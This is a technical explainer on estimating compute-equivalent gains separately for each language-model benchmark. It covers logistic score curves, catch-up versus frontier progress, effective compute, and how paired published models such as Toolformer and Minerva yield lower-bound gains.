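# Estimating compute-equivalent gains separately for each language model benchmark

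## What a compute-equivalent gain is and why it belongs to one benchmark

A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) measures an improvement in how developers build language models. It is the factor by which they would have had to increase training compute under an older method to match a newer method's score on a given test. Researchers estimate CEGs to separate two causes of progress that usually occur together, since developers use more compute for each generation of models and also get better at using it.

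Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common approximation is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where parameters are the numbers in the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words that make up the training text. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, using about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. A model's "recipe" is everything else about how developers build it: the architecture, the training method, the data, and the post-training that follows the main run.

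A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, usually the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. A recipe's score curve plots the benchmark scores of models that share the recipe and differ only in training compute against the logarithm of that compute. Equal distances along the horizontal axis represent equal multiples of compute, and a tenfold change is called a decade. On most benchmarks the curve rises. A better recipe has a curve further to the left because it reaches the same score with less compute.

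### The calculation

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sets out the calculation in four steps. They were meant for post-training changes, such as teaching a model to use a calculator, but they work for any change of recipe.

1. Measure the score of the old recipe at training compute C.
2. Measure the score of the new recipe at the same C.
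3. Estimate C′, the training compute at which the old recipe would match the new recipe's score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose that at 10^23 FLOP the old recipe scores 40% on some benchmark and the new recipe scores 60%. If the old recipe would need 4 × 10^23 FLOP to reach 60%, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is 4. On a graph of score against log10 of compute, the horizontal shift between the two curves at a score of 60% is about 0.6, and the CEG is 10 raised to that shift (10^0.6 ≈ 4).

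Most of the difficulty is in estimating C′, because usually nobody has trained the old recipe with exactly that much compute. Researchers have to interpolate between existing models or extrapolate beyond them. Davidson and colleagues also require compute-optimal training, meaning the split between parameters and tokens that gives the best performance for the compute used. Otherwise, part of the measured gain may only reflect an old model that was the wrong size for its compute budget.

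The gain can also be defined by how much less compute the new recipe needs to match the old score, rather than how much more the old recipe needs to match the new one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it this way, as a function f(C) such that the new recipe with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old recipe with compute C. In the example, a new recipe that reached 40% with 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP would again have a gain of 4. The two definitions agree when the score curves are parallel. Otherwise, the gain depends on the amount of compute at which it is measured.

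### Why convert scores to compute, and what the conversion leaves out

Raw benchmark scores are hard to compare. Ten points on a competition mathematics test and ten points on a general knowledge test may represent very different amounts of progress, and some benchmarks do not use percentages at all. Equal gains can also mean different things within one test. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, observe that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%. The first gain cuts the error rate about 500-fold, while the second cuts it by less than half. Training compute offers a common unit because more of it improves performance on a wide range of tasks in a fairly regular way.

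Although CEGs share a common unit, each one measures improvement only on a particular benchmark. Davidson and colleagues warn that a change with a CEG of 5 on one benchmark may be less useful overall than five times the training compute. Extra training compute tends to help on many kinds of task, whereas many other improvements help on only a few. For example, access to a calculator raises scores on arithmetic, but five times the training compute would probably also make a model better at translation, coding and history.

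Even a fairly general improvement can produce different gains on different tasks. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first "reasoning model", with extra training in working through a problem step by step before answering. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Berg (2025) estimate o1's compute-equivalent gain over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, at about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. They cite reports of minimal improvement in personal writing and editing, where the gain would be effectively 1.

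The gain also depends on how steeply the old recipe's score rises with compute, which varies by benchmark. Suppose a new recipe adds ten points on each of two tests, and scores rise linearly with log compute. If a tenfold increase in compute would have raised the old recipe's score by ten points on the first test, the gain there is 10. If the same increase would have raised it by twenty points on the second, the gain there is only about 3.

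On some benchmarks, more compute does not raise the score at all. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) screens eleven benchmarks on small models. On WinoGrande, where the model must work out what a pronoun refers to, average accuracy stayed at chance at every compute budget (50.8% at 10^20 FLOP, where guessing yields 50%). On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell as compute rose. If a new recipe did better on either test, there would be no C′ in the data to put in the numerator. Where the old curve rises only slightly, the gain comes out very large, and Davidson and colleagues caution that a high CEG may reflect weak returns to compute rather than a strong improvement.

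### The logistic curve and the logit

A straight line cannot describe a percentage score for long, because the score has a floor and a ceiling. Scores tend to stay low while a test is too hard, climb through a middle range, and level off once the test has become easy. Researchers often describe this S-shape with a logistic curve. If p is the score as a fraction between 0 and 1, and x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, then

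$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + s x)}}$$

where a fixes the curve's position and s its steepness. The logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), straightens the curve: under this formula, logit(p) = a + s·x. The horizontal shift is then a simple division,

$$\log_{10}(\mathrm{CEG}) = \frac{\mathrm{logit}(p_{\text{new}}) - \mathrm{logit}(p_{\text{old}})}{s}$$

with both scores taken at the same compute and s taken from the old recipe.

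In the example above, the score rises from 40% to 60%, or from −0.41 to +0.41 in logits, a gain of 0.81. If the old recipe gains 1.35 logits per decade of compute, the shift is 0.6 of a decade and the CEG is 4. If the slope were half as steep and both scores stayed the same, the shift would double to 1.2 decades and the CEG would be 16. An error in the slope changes the exponent of the CEG, which is one reason to be wary of very large estimates based on a handful of models.

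The logit also supports Hernandez and Brown's remark about accuracy, since going from 94.99% to 99.99% is an increase of 6.3 logits, while going from 89% to 94% is an increase of only 0.66.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) points out that real benchmarks need two adjustments, one for the chance level and one for the maximum attainable score. The chance level is 25% on a test with four options per question. The maximum may be below 100% because some questions or answer keys contain errors. A common remedy is to rescale the score as p = (score − chance) / (maximum − chance) before taking the logit.

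### Innovation gains, total gains and annual rates

In discussions of AI progress, a factor such as "10×" can refer to any of three quantities. An innovation gain is the CEG of one change to the recipe. A total gain compares the recipes of two dates, including every change made between them. An annual rate is the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed score falls in one year. If the total gain over T years is G, the average annual rate is G^(1/T).

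Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition shows several ways to report an efficiency gain, and the same arithmetic applies to language models. They measured how much compute it took to train a network to the accuracy of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. GoogLeNet, a later design, needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, and by 2019 EfficientNet needed 44 times less. A 44-fold gain over seven years means that efficiency doubled about every 16 months, or rose by a factor of roughly 1.7 a year. These figures describe the same history, but it can look fast or slow if one of them is quoted without saying what it measures.

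Multiplying the gains from individual innovations does not always give their combined gain. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual innovations from a small language model and measured the gain from each, using prediction error on held-out text instead of a benchmark. The product of the separate gains was 21.7, but the gain was 7.9 when they measured the innovations together.

Units also cause confusion. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given performance has halved every 8.4 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) restates this estimate as a rate of 0.99 per year. This is a continuous growth rate, in natural-logarithm units, and it corresponds to a factor of e^0.99, or about 2.7, per year. A reader who mistook 0.99 for the annual factor would conclude that almost nothing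 had changed.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

An annual rate should also specify what is improving. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a level that some model has already reached. For example, if the first model to score 60% took 10^24 FLOP, catch-up progress determines how soon another can reach that score with 10^23 FLOP. Frontier progress is how quickly the best models improve because of better recipes, for a given growth in compute.

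Catch-up is easier to observe than frontier progress because it can be measured from release dates, benchmark scores and estimates of training compute. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating how well an old recipe would have done with far more compute than anyone gave it at the time.

Catch-up progress and frontier progress can move at different speeds. Once a strong model exists, developers can train smaller models on its output, which is called distillation. This reduces the compute needed to catch up but does much less to advance the frontier. Anson Ho (2026) notes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that if the largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP, distillation shifts the score curve to the left but does not make higher capabilities reachable at 10^25 FLOP. Catch-up measurements, however, miss the savings that first made a capability possible. Hernandez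 and Brown suggest that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, to the level of the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. A catch-up measurement for Go starts only once AlphaGo exists, so it leaves out that saving. For the same reason, Hernandez and Brown think their 44-fold figure may strongly understate progress in image classification.

For regulation, catch-up is often the relevant quantity. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, points out that a legal threshold set in training compute has to come down as dangerous capabilities take less compute to reach. It cites estimates of the yearly reduction from 3× to 60×. These estimates differ partly because they use different definitions. The 3× covers only pre-training, the main training run on general text, while Scher's 60× is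 a catch-up rate that includes post-training.

News reports often describe frontier progress as a rise in the best score, which is different from a CEG. Epoch AI reports that the top score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. That rise reflects both larger training runs and better training recipes, so a CEG can't be calculated from it without separating the two.

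### Effective compute

A model's effective compute is its actual training compute multiplied by the gain of its recipe. A model trained on 10^23 FLOP, with a recipe whose gain is 4, has an effective compute of 4 × 10^23 FLOP relative to the old recipe. Effective compute conveniently combines hardware, spending and better methods in one number, and forecasters rely on it. For example, Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which estimates when transformative AI might arrive, adjusts "physical FLOP" for algorithmic progress to obtain "effective FLOP".

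Hernandez and Brown made an early calculation of this kind. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and they measured a 25-fold efficiency gain on image classification over the same period. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. But the 25-fold gain was measured on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, while the largest runs included game-playing systems. For machine translation, they found a 61-fold gain in only three years. They thought 25 was probably too low for the systems they had in mind and called this part of their paper more speculative than the rest.

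The multiplication makes sense only if a single gain describes the recipe. If the gain is 4 on mathematics and 1 on translation, the same model has two values of effective compute, and their average describes neither skill. Chaining gains over several years makes this worse, because a tenfold gain on mathematics one year and a tenfold gain on programming the next do not make a hundredfold gain on either. The best current models are uneven in this way. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score on the Capabilities Index in September 2026. It led on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering, although a single effective-compute figure per model would have put it first on both.

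## When benchmarks should give the same gain and when they should not

Two benchmarks should give the same compute-equivalent gain if extra compute and a better recipe both raise their scores through one underlying quantity. If several quantities matter, and the recipe improves some more than others, the gains should differ. The formulas below make this precise and show what researchers would have to measure to find out which case applies. F stands for training compute and C for capability.

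### When only pretraining loss matters

Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts the next token in ordinary text, so lower is better. Some papers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Suppose the score on benchmark j is g_j(L), a function of the loss L and nothing else. Each benchmark can have its own function, of almost any shape, as long as the score rises when the loss falls. Suppose also that a new recipe reaches every loss with m times less compute, so that L_new(F) = L_old(mF). Then

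$$\text{score}_{j,\text{new}}(F) = g_j(L_{\text{new}}(F)) = g_j(L_{\text{old}}(mF)) = \text{score}_{j,\text{old}}(mF)$$

The old recipe matches the new one on every benchmark j when given m times as much compute. Scores on a hard mathematics test and an easy reading test may rise by very different numbers of points, but the compute-equivalent gain is m on both.

There is decent evidence that loss predicts scores among models built with the same recipe. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that it does so regardless of model size or the amount of training data. But a compute-equivalent gain compares two recipes, so the relation also has to hold when the recipe changes. In *LLMs on the Line* (2025), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested this by plotting loss on benchmark answers against loss on general text for more than 6,000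 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. The curve hardly moved when they switched from Llama, a transformer, to Mamba, which has a very different architecture, or when they changed model size or optimiser settings.

Changing the training data moved the curve a lot. Two of the Llama models were the same size and were trained on about the same amount of text, one from FineWeb-Edu (web pages chosen for educational value) and the other from C4 (a broader web collection). Both had an average loss of 3.58 across five bodies of text. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the FineWeb-Edu model had a loss of 2.24 on the correct answers, compared with 5.33 for the C4 model. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, the C4 model was slightly better, at 2.95 compared with 3.02. Judging by these losses, switching from C4 to FineWeb-Edu would give a gain above 1 on MMLU and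 below 1 on HellaSwag.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, therefore restrict the loss-only argument to research that keeps the data fixed. They argue that an architecture that needs less compute to reach each loss on the same data also needs less compute to reach each capability. They compared two transformer designs that place the normalisation layers differently, and on several simple tasks accuracy followed the same trend against loss for both. Their models had at most 134 million parameters, so this is little evidence about harder tasks.

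Benchmarks can give different gains even when the training data is held fixed. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained many models on the same 125 billion tokens. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of the network's many subnetworks, called experts, so the model can have many parameters while using little compute per token. Scores on HellaSwag and on TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, tracked training loss closely. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, models with identical loss scored differently, and those that used more compute per token did better. Adding experts kept reducing the loss, but beyond a certain point it made GSM8K results worse. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested neither mixture-of-experts models nor a benchmark devoted to mathematics, which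 may be why architecture mattered so little in their results.

### When one capability determines every score

Loss could be an unreliable guide and a single number might still describe how capable a model is. Ho and colleagues use a model of this kind:

$$\text{score} = \sigma(\alpha(C - D)), \qquad C = k\ln F + b$$

Here σ is the logistic function, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply its score responds to capability. The constant k is the capability that each unit of log compute adds, and b is the quality of the recipe.

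Suppose a new recipe raises b by Δb. To match it, the old recipe needs an amount of compute F′ that gives the same capability:

$$k\ln F' + b = k\ln F + b + \Delta b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \ln\frac{F'}{F} = \frac{\Delta b}{k}$$

The gain is e^(Δb/k). Neither α nor D appears in it, so every benchmark's curve shifts by the same distance.

For example, suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds 1 unit of capability and the new recipe adds 0.5. The gain is 10^0.5, or about 3.2. On a benchmark with α = 1 whose difficulty equals the old model's capability, the score rises from 50% to 62%. On another with α = 4 and a difficulty 0.25 higher, it rises from 27% to 73%. The second jump is much bigger, but extra compute also raises the logit four times as much on that benchmark, so the old recipe still needs 3.2 times as much compute to catch up.

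A one-capability model therefore allows only one gain per recipe at a given level of compute. If a recipe helps more with programming than with geometry, the difference can appear only in the residuals, the gaps between actual and predicted scores. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than predicted on a programming benchmark and lower than predicted on one that uses images. This model is built on the assumption that a recipe's gain is the same on every benchmark, so the fit alone can't confirm that it is.

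### When benchmarks draw on two skills

*Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) allows for several skills, such as reasoning and following instructions. Each benchmark has a "loading" on each skill, which is the skill's weight in the benchmark's logit. Each model family has its own starting level in each skill, but extra parameters and data have the same effect in all families.

With two skills, let w₁ and w₂ be a benchmark's loadings. If a decade of compute raises the skills by β₁ and β₂, and a new recipe raises them by δ₁ and δ₂, the horizontal shift in decades is

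$$\log_{10}(\mathrm{CEG}) = \frac{w_1\delta_1 + w_2\delta_2}{w_1\beta_1 + w_2\beta_2}$$

Suppose a decade of compute raises both skills by 1, while the new recipe raises the first by 0.2 and the second by 1.0. The recipe then shifts a benchmark with loadings of 0.9 and 0.1 by 0.28 decades, a gain of 1.9, and one with loadings of 0.1 and 0.9 by 0.92 decades, a gain of 8.3. As long as the loadings are positive, the shift is a weighted average of the shifts for the separate skills, so no benchmark in this example could show a gain below 1.6 or above 10. The gains would agree only if the recipe improved both skills in the same proportion as compute does.

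Some changes improve one skill and harm another. A looped model passes its input through the same layers more than once, which adds computation without adding parameters. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary 24-layer model with a 12-layer model looped twice, using the same data and training compute. Looping raised the average score on mathematical word problems from 29.3% to 34.3% but lowered the score on factual recall questions from 11.2% to 9.3%. The gain from looping is therefore above 1 for mathematics and below 1 for recall. Looping would seem to make little difference if we looked only at the average across 15 tasks, which rose from 26.0% to 26.5%. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) describes the reverse pattern for mixture-of-experts models, where adding experts helps memorisation more than reasoning.

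Benchmark scores usually correlate strongly with one another, but this doesn't have to mean that the benchmarks measure a single capability or have the same gain, because more compute raises all the skills together. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmarks that captures the most variation between models, accounts for 79.4% of the variance in scores. Much of that variance could come from differences in compute. Suppose models are spread evenly over four orders of magnitude of compute, and half are built with each recipe. For the two benchmarks above, the first principal component would then account for about 98% of the variance in logits, even though their gains, 1.9 and 8.3, differ by a factor of about four.

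In *Sloth*, skills depend on parameters and training tokens separately, as well as on their product. Ten times more compute can therefore have different effects depending on whether developers use it for a larger model or more text. To calculate a gain with a model like *Sloth*'s, a researcher has to decide how to divide the old recipe's extra compute between parameters and tokens.

### When the curves are not parallel

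The examples so far have assumed parallel score curves, where a new recipe moves a benchmark's curve sideways without changing its slope. Even the more flexible models commonly make this assumption. For instance, *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) gives each model family its own abilities but leaves family-specific slopes to future work.

Without the assumption, one benchmark can have many gains. Let x be the base-10 logarithm of training compute, and suppose the logit of the score is x − 24 under the old recipe and 1.5(x − 23.5) under the new one. The compute needed for three scores is then:

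| Score | Old recipe, log₁₀ FLOP | New recipe, log₁₀ FLOP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.61 | 22.58 | 1.1× |
| 50% | 24.00 | 23.50 | 3.2× |
| 80% | 25.39 | 24.42 | 9.2× |

The curves cross at a score of about 18%, below which the old recipe is more efficient. The size of the gain also depends on which recipe's score is used as the target. At 10^24 FLOP, the old recipe scores 50% and the new one 68%. The old recipe would need 5.6 times more compute to reach 68%, while the new recipe could reach 50% with 3.2 times less. Both numbers are correct measures of the gain at 10^24 FLOP, under the two definitions that Davidson et al. and Gundlach et al. use.

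Slopes can change because an improvement is "scale-dependent". Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* defines this as reducing pretraining loss by more, relative to older methods, when more compute is used. For example, Gundlach and colleagues measured gains of 7.9 and 29 for the same architecture change at two levels of loss.

Scale dependence can make benchmarks appear to disagree even if models have only one capability. Suppose the two lines in the example describe capability itself. An easy benchmark, on which models score 50% when their capability is 0, shows a gain of 3.2 at that score. On a harder benchmark, models might need a capability of 1.39 to score 50%, and the gain would be 9.2. The gains differ because the harder benchmark tests the models at a higher capability, not because the recipe favours either benchmark. If a researcher compared the two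 recipes at the same compute, both benchmarks would give the same gain.

Biologists face the same problem when they compare two preparations of a drug or an antibody. They plot a response against the logarithm of the dose and estimate relative potency from the horizontal distance between the curves, but they first check that the curves are parallel. *Establishment of the first International Standard for human anti-typhoid capsular Vi polysaccharide* reported potency only when the ratio of the slopes was between 0.80 and 1.25. *The First WHO International Standard for Harmonizing the Biological Activity of Bevacizumab*, on a cancer drug, also required the curves to have similar upper and lower limits.

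The two recipes in the table have a slope ratio of 1.5 and would fail that test. Even the biologists' tolerance might be too loose for language models, whose scores can rise slowly with compute. If scores rise by 1 logit for each tenfold increase in compute under the old recipe and by 1.25 under the new one, the compute-equivalent gain at a score of 80% is still 3.6 times the gain at 20%.

### When no amount of compute is enough

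The old recipe's scores may level off below the score that the new recipe reaches, for example because the old training data lacks something the benchmark requires. The gain is then undefined, or informally infinite, because no finite amount of compute would close the gap.

Estimates become unstable well before the new recipe's score reaches the old recipe's ceiling. Suppose the old recipe's score can never exceed 60% and follows the curve 0.6·σ(x − 24), where x is the base-10 logarithm of compute in FLOP. If a new recipe scores 50% with 10^24 FLOP, its gain is about 41. At 55% the gain would be 250, and at 59% about 12,000. A researcher who didn't know about the ceiling and fitted an ordinary logistic curve could report a modest, finite gain for a score that the old recipe can never reach.

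At the bottom of the curve, a benchmark can't determine a gain because models score at chance. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* describes tasks on which this continues until a model's loss falls below a threshold. While the models from both recipes are still at chance, their scores match at many different amounts of compute.

### What would tell the cases apart

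Plotting benchmark scores against pretraining loss for both recipes directly tests the loss-only theory. Saunshi and colleagues call such graphs "isoplots". On recall of facts, their looped and ordinary models followed nearly the same line. On mathematical word problems, the looped models scored higher at equal loss, which the loss-only theory rules out. *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning* (2024) reports that a method that adds layers to a model during training also gave better benchmark scores at a similar or worse loss.

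The other theories make predictions about the gains themselves:

| Situation | Gains on different benchmarks at the same compute | Gain on one benchmark as compute rises |
|---|---|---|
| Only loss matters | Equal to each other and to the gain measured on loss | Constant, or changes identically on every benchmark |
| One capability | Equal to each other, but possibly different from the gain measured on loss | Constant, or changes identically on every benchmark |
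| Two skills, parallel curves | Different, in line with each benchmark's loadings | Constant |
| Unequal slopes | Equal or different | Changes steadily |
| Old recipe has a ceiling | Undefined on the affected benchmark, possibly finite on others | Grows without limit as the new recipe's score nears the ceiling |

Testing the two-skill prediction requires loadings estimated from other models, because otherwise a researcher could explain any set of gains by choosing suitable loadings afterwards. Errors in the slopes can also create false differences between gains. For example, if the slope on one benchmark is estimated 30% too low, a gain of 3.2 there will appear to be 5.2.

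Testing the last column requires several models of different sizes for each recipe, and researchers usually have to fit a smooth curve through the models' scores. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data on how benchmark performance changes with pretraining loss and found that only 39% of cases closely fit a linear trend after a suitable transformation. Irregularity alone doesn't change the gain. If one recipe's curve is the other's shifted sideways, the horizontal gap between them is the same at every score, whatever their shape. But a smooth curve fitted to a few points on an irregular curve can have the wrong slope, so the two recipes' fitted slopes may differ even when the true gain is constant. A changing gain is therefore good evidence of unequal slopes only where smooth curves fit both recipes' scores well.

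## Gains inferred from pairs of published models

Papers that introduce a new technique often test it on only two or three model sizes, too few to trace a score curve. For these papers, Davidson and colleagues looked for a small model with the technique that outscored a larger model without it, then divided the larger model's training compute by the smaller model's. This ratio is a lower bound on the compute-equivalent gain.

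The figures below cover post-training techniques from 2020 to 2023, such as better prompts, access to tools and extra training on specialised data. Developers have since made several of these techniques standard, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. They don't measure what the same techniques would add to a current model.

### Why the ratio is a lower bound

Suppose an improved model trained with compute F_E scores p, and an unimproved model trained with more compute, F_L, scores less than p. If the old recipe's score rises with compute, it will need some amount F′ greater than F_L to reach p. Therefore

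$$\mathrm{CEG} = \frac{F'}{F_E} > \frac{F_L}{F_E}$$

For example, suppose the old recipe scores 20%, 40% and 60% at 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, and an improved model scores 45% at 10^22. The improved model's score falls between the old recipe's scores at 10 and 100 times its compute, so the gain is between 10 and 100. If the old recipe's score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute in that range, the gain is about 18.

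The argument fails if the two models differ in some other way that affects the score, or if the smaller model scores higher by chance. It also requires the larger model's training to be compute-optimal. Google trained all its PaLM models, which appear in several of the estimates, on 780 billion tokens. For the largest, PaLM 540B, that is only 1.4 tokens per parameter, far below the roughly 20 that later became standard advice, so a ratio based on this model can overstate the true gain.

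### Which pairs count

In the appendix to their paper, Davidson and colleagues set out rules for choosing pairs. The larger model must lack the improvement and must have used more training compute. If possible, the smaller model should score higher, and the two should share an architecture and training method apart from their size and amount of training data.

These conditions can be relaxed when no pair of models meets all of them. If the improved model scores slightly below the unimproved one, the compute ratio can serve as a rough point estimate. If the unimproved model comes in at least three sizes, a curve fitted to their results can provide the point estimate instead. If no two models share a recipe, the most similar pair can be used, as was necessary for two of the 13 estimates.

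When several pairs are available for a benchmark, the highest gain is used unless there is a specific reason to reject a pair. For example, the improved model may also have other improvements, or a stronger unimproved model may be available for comparison, which lowers the gain. If a paper tried several amounts of data for fine-tuning (further training after the main run), the results for the largest amount are used. Some benchmarks are excluded, including those graded by a language model and those that measure fairness or safety.

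### Toolformer

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with about 6 billion parameters, to call a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a question-answering system and a translator. The fine-tuning added about 0.1% to GPT-J's training compute of 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP. They compared the fine-tuned model with GPT-3 (3.1 × 10^23 FLOP) and Meta's OPT-66B (1.1 × 10^23 FLOP). Beating GPT-3 on a benchmark therefore implies a gain of over 20, and beating OPT-66B implies a gain of over 7.

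| Benchmark (scores in %) | GPT-J | Toolformer | OPT-66B | GPT-3 | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx (facts) | 31.9 | 53.5 | 30.1 | 39.8 | Over 20 |
| ASDiv (mathematical word problems) | 7.5 | 40.4 | 6.0 | 14.0 | Over 20 |
| TempLAMA (facts that change over time) | 13.7 | 16.3 | 14.5 | 15.5 | Over 20 |
| Dateset (questions about dates) | 3.9 | 27.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 | Over 20 |
| Natural Questions (general questions) | 12.8 | 17.7 | 11.4 | 22.6 | Over 7 |
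| MLQA, German (questions in German about an English text) | 16.5 | 13.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 | None |

These bounds look similar but cover very different results. On ASDiv, Toolformer scored almost three times as high as GPT-3, while on TempLAMA it was less than one point ahead. Dateset includes questions such as what day of the week it was 30 days ago. A model cannot learn today's date from old text, however much of it it trains on, so a bound of "over 20" is a strange way to describe what a calendar adds.

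The columns for the unimproved models also show a problem with comparing different families. GPT-J without any tools outscored OPT-66B on Natural Questions, so the same reasoning would give it a gain of over 7 with no improvement. On Dateset it outscored GPT-3, which would be a gain of over 20. Some of Toolformer's apparent gain on these benchmarks must therefore come from differences between the model families.

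Translation shows why the rules need judgement. Toolformer beat GPT-3 in five of the six languages in MLQA, which would imply a gain of over 20 in each. But GPT-3 did badly mostly because it did not follow the instruction to answer in English. Against GPT-J, Toolformer did better in three languages and worse in three. Davidson and colleagues concluded that there was no significant gain, which seems right, although applying their rules mechanically would have given a different answer.

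### Differences within other studies

Gains from other techniques varied at least as much between benchmarks:

| Technique | Largest reported gain | Other reported gains |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting (solved examples in the prompt) | Over 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks | About 2 on PhysicalQA and CoQA |
| Chain-of-thought prompting (examples that show the reasoning) | Over 67 on joining the last letters of words | About 9 on GSM8K, MAWPS and questions about sport; less on other mathematics and common-sense tests |
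| RETRO (retrieval of similar text from a database) | 43 on Wikitext103 | 8 to 17 on C4; almost none on LAMBADA and Curation Corpus |
| Minerva (fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text) | Over 67 on MATH and OCWCourses | About 5 on GSM8K and MMLU-STEM |
| WebGPT (use of a web browser) | Over 220 on TruthfulQA, when also choosing the best of several answers | Over 13 on ELI5, a set of questions that need long answers |
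| InstructGPT (fine-tuning on human demonstrations and ratings) | Over 3,900 on following instructions | Over 130 on TruthfulQA and two summarisation tests; none on many language tests |

Some techniques have estimates on only one kind of test. Having a second model check 100 candidate answers gave a gain of over 26 on GSM8K, but producing each answer took about 200 times as much compute. The compute-equivalent gain excludes this increase because it counts only training compute. Training the checker on every step of a solution, instead of only the final answer, gave a further gain of about 8 on mathematics. On programming, the estimates were about 6 for the methods AlphaCode used to train on and select solutions, and over 22 for fine-tuning a model on puzzles it had written and solved.

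Davidson and colleagues put the typical gain at 5 to 30 on "relevant benchmarks". The qualification matters because researchers who introduce a technique tend to choose tests on which it should help.

The gain from retrieval can depend heavily on the benchmark's text. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) describes RETRO, a model that looks up passages similar to the one it is continuing. On Wikitext103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, a RETRO model with 172 million parameters outperformed a model without retrieval that had about 7 billion, partly because the database contained some of the same text. In a separate test with a small model, retrieval from Wikipedia reduced perplexity from 23.0 to 19.0, while retrieval from the full database reduced it to 3.9. Borgeaud and colleagues attribute only a modest share of RETRO's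 overall gains to this overlap, and retrieval still helped on passages that shared almost nothing with the database. On Curation Corpus, where the task is to predict the summary of an article already in the prompt, there was little useful to look up.

Minerva's gains differ more between easier and harder tests than between STEM and mathematics, the split described in the summary by Davidson and colleagues, which gives a gain of about 5 on STEM benchmarks and over 67 on mathematics. GSM8K, with a gain of 5, consists of school mathematics problems, while OCWCourses, with a gain of over 67, includes chemistry and physics. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reports that Minerva 8B scored 14.1% on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, and PaLM 540B scored 8.8%. On GSM8K, even Minerva 62B scored below PaLM 540B (52.4%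 against 56.5%), so the gain there is below 9.

Here the upper bound on one benchmark is below the lower bound on another, which is much better evidence that gains differ than two lower bounds would be. Two lower bounds can't show a difference, because gains of "over 9" on one benchmark and "over 67" on another could both be 100.

The figure of 3,900 for InstructGPT is the least reliable in the table. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on examples of people following instructions, then trained it further to produce answers that people preferred. Davidson and colleagues multiplied a gain of 30 from the examples by a gain of 130 from the preference training. No two models in the comparison differed 3,900-fold in compute. Multiplying the gains assumes that the examples would have helped a model 130 times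 larger just as much. In a footnote, Davidson and colleagues multiply 4 by 130 instead and get 520. Another weakness is that the models were scored by how often human judges preferred their answers, which is what the training aimed to raise, and Davidson and colleagues call the result overly optimistic.

### Keeping the highest gain

If every pair gives a true lower bound and the gain is the same at all scales, it makes sense to keep only the highest bound. For example, if one pair shows that the gain is over 7 and another shows that it is over 20, the first bound is redundant. If the gain changes with scale, the highest bound applies only to the size of model that produced it.

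When scores are noisy, basing the bound on the largest model beaten tends to select wins that are due to chance. Minerva's gain of over 67 on OCWCourses depends on Minerva 8B scoring 7.7% and PaLM 540B scoring 7.1%, or 21 and 19 of the benchmark's 272 problems. If Minerva 8B had solved three fewer, the largest model it beat would have been PaLM 62B, and the bound would have dropped from 67 to about 7.

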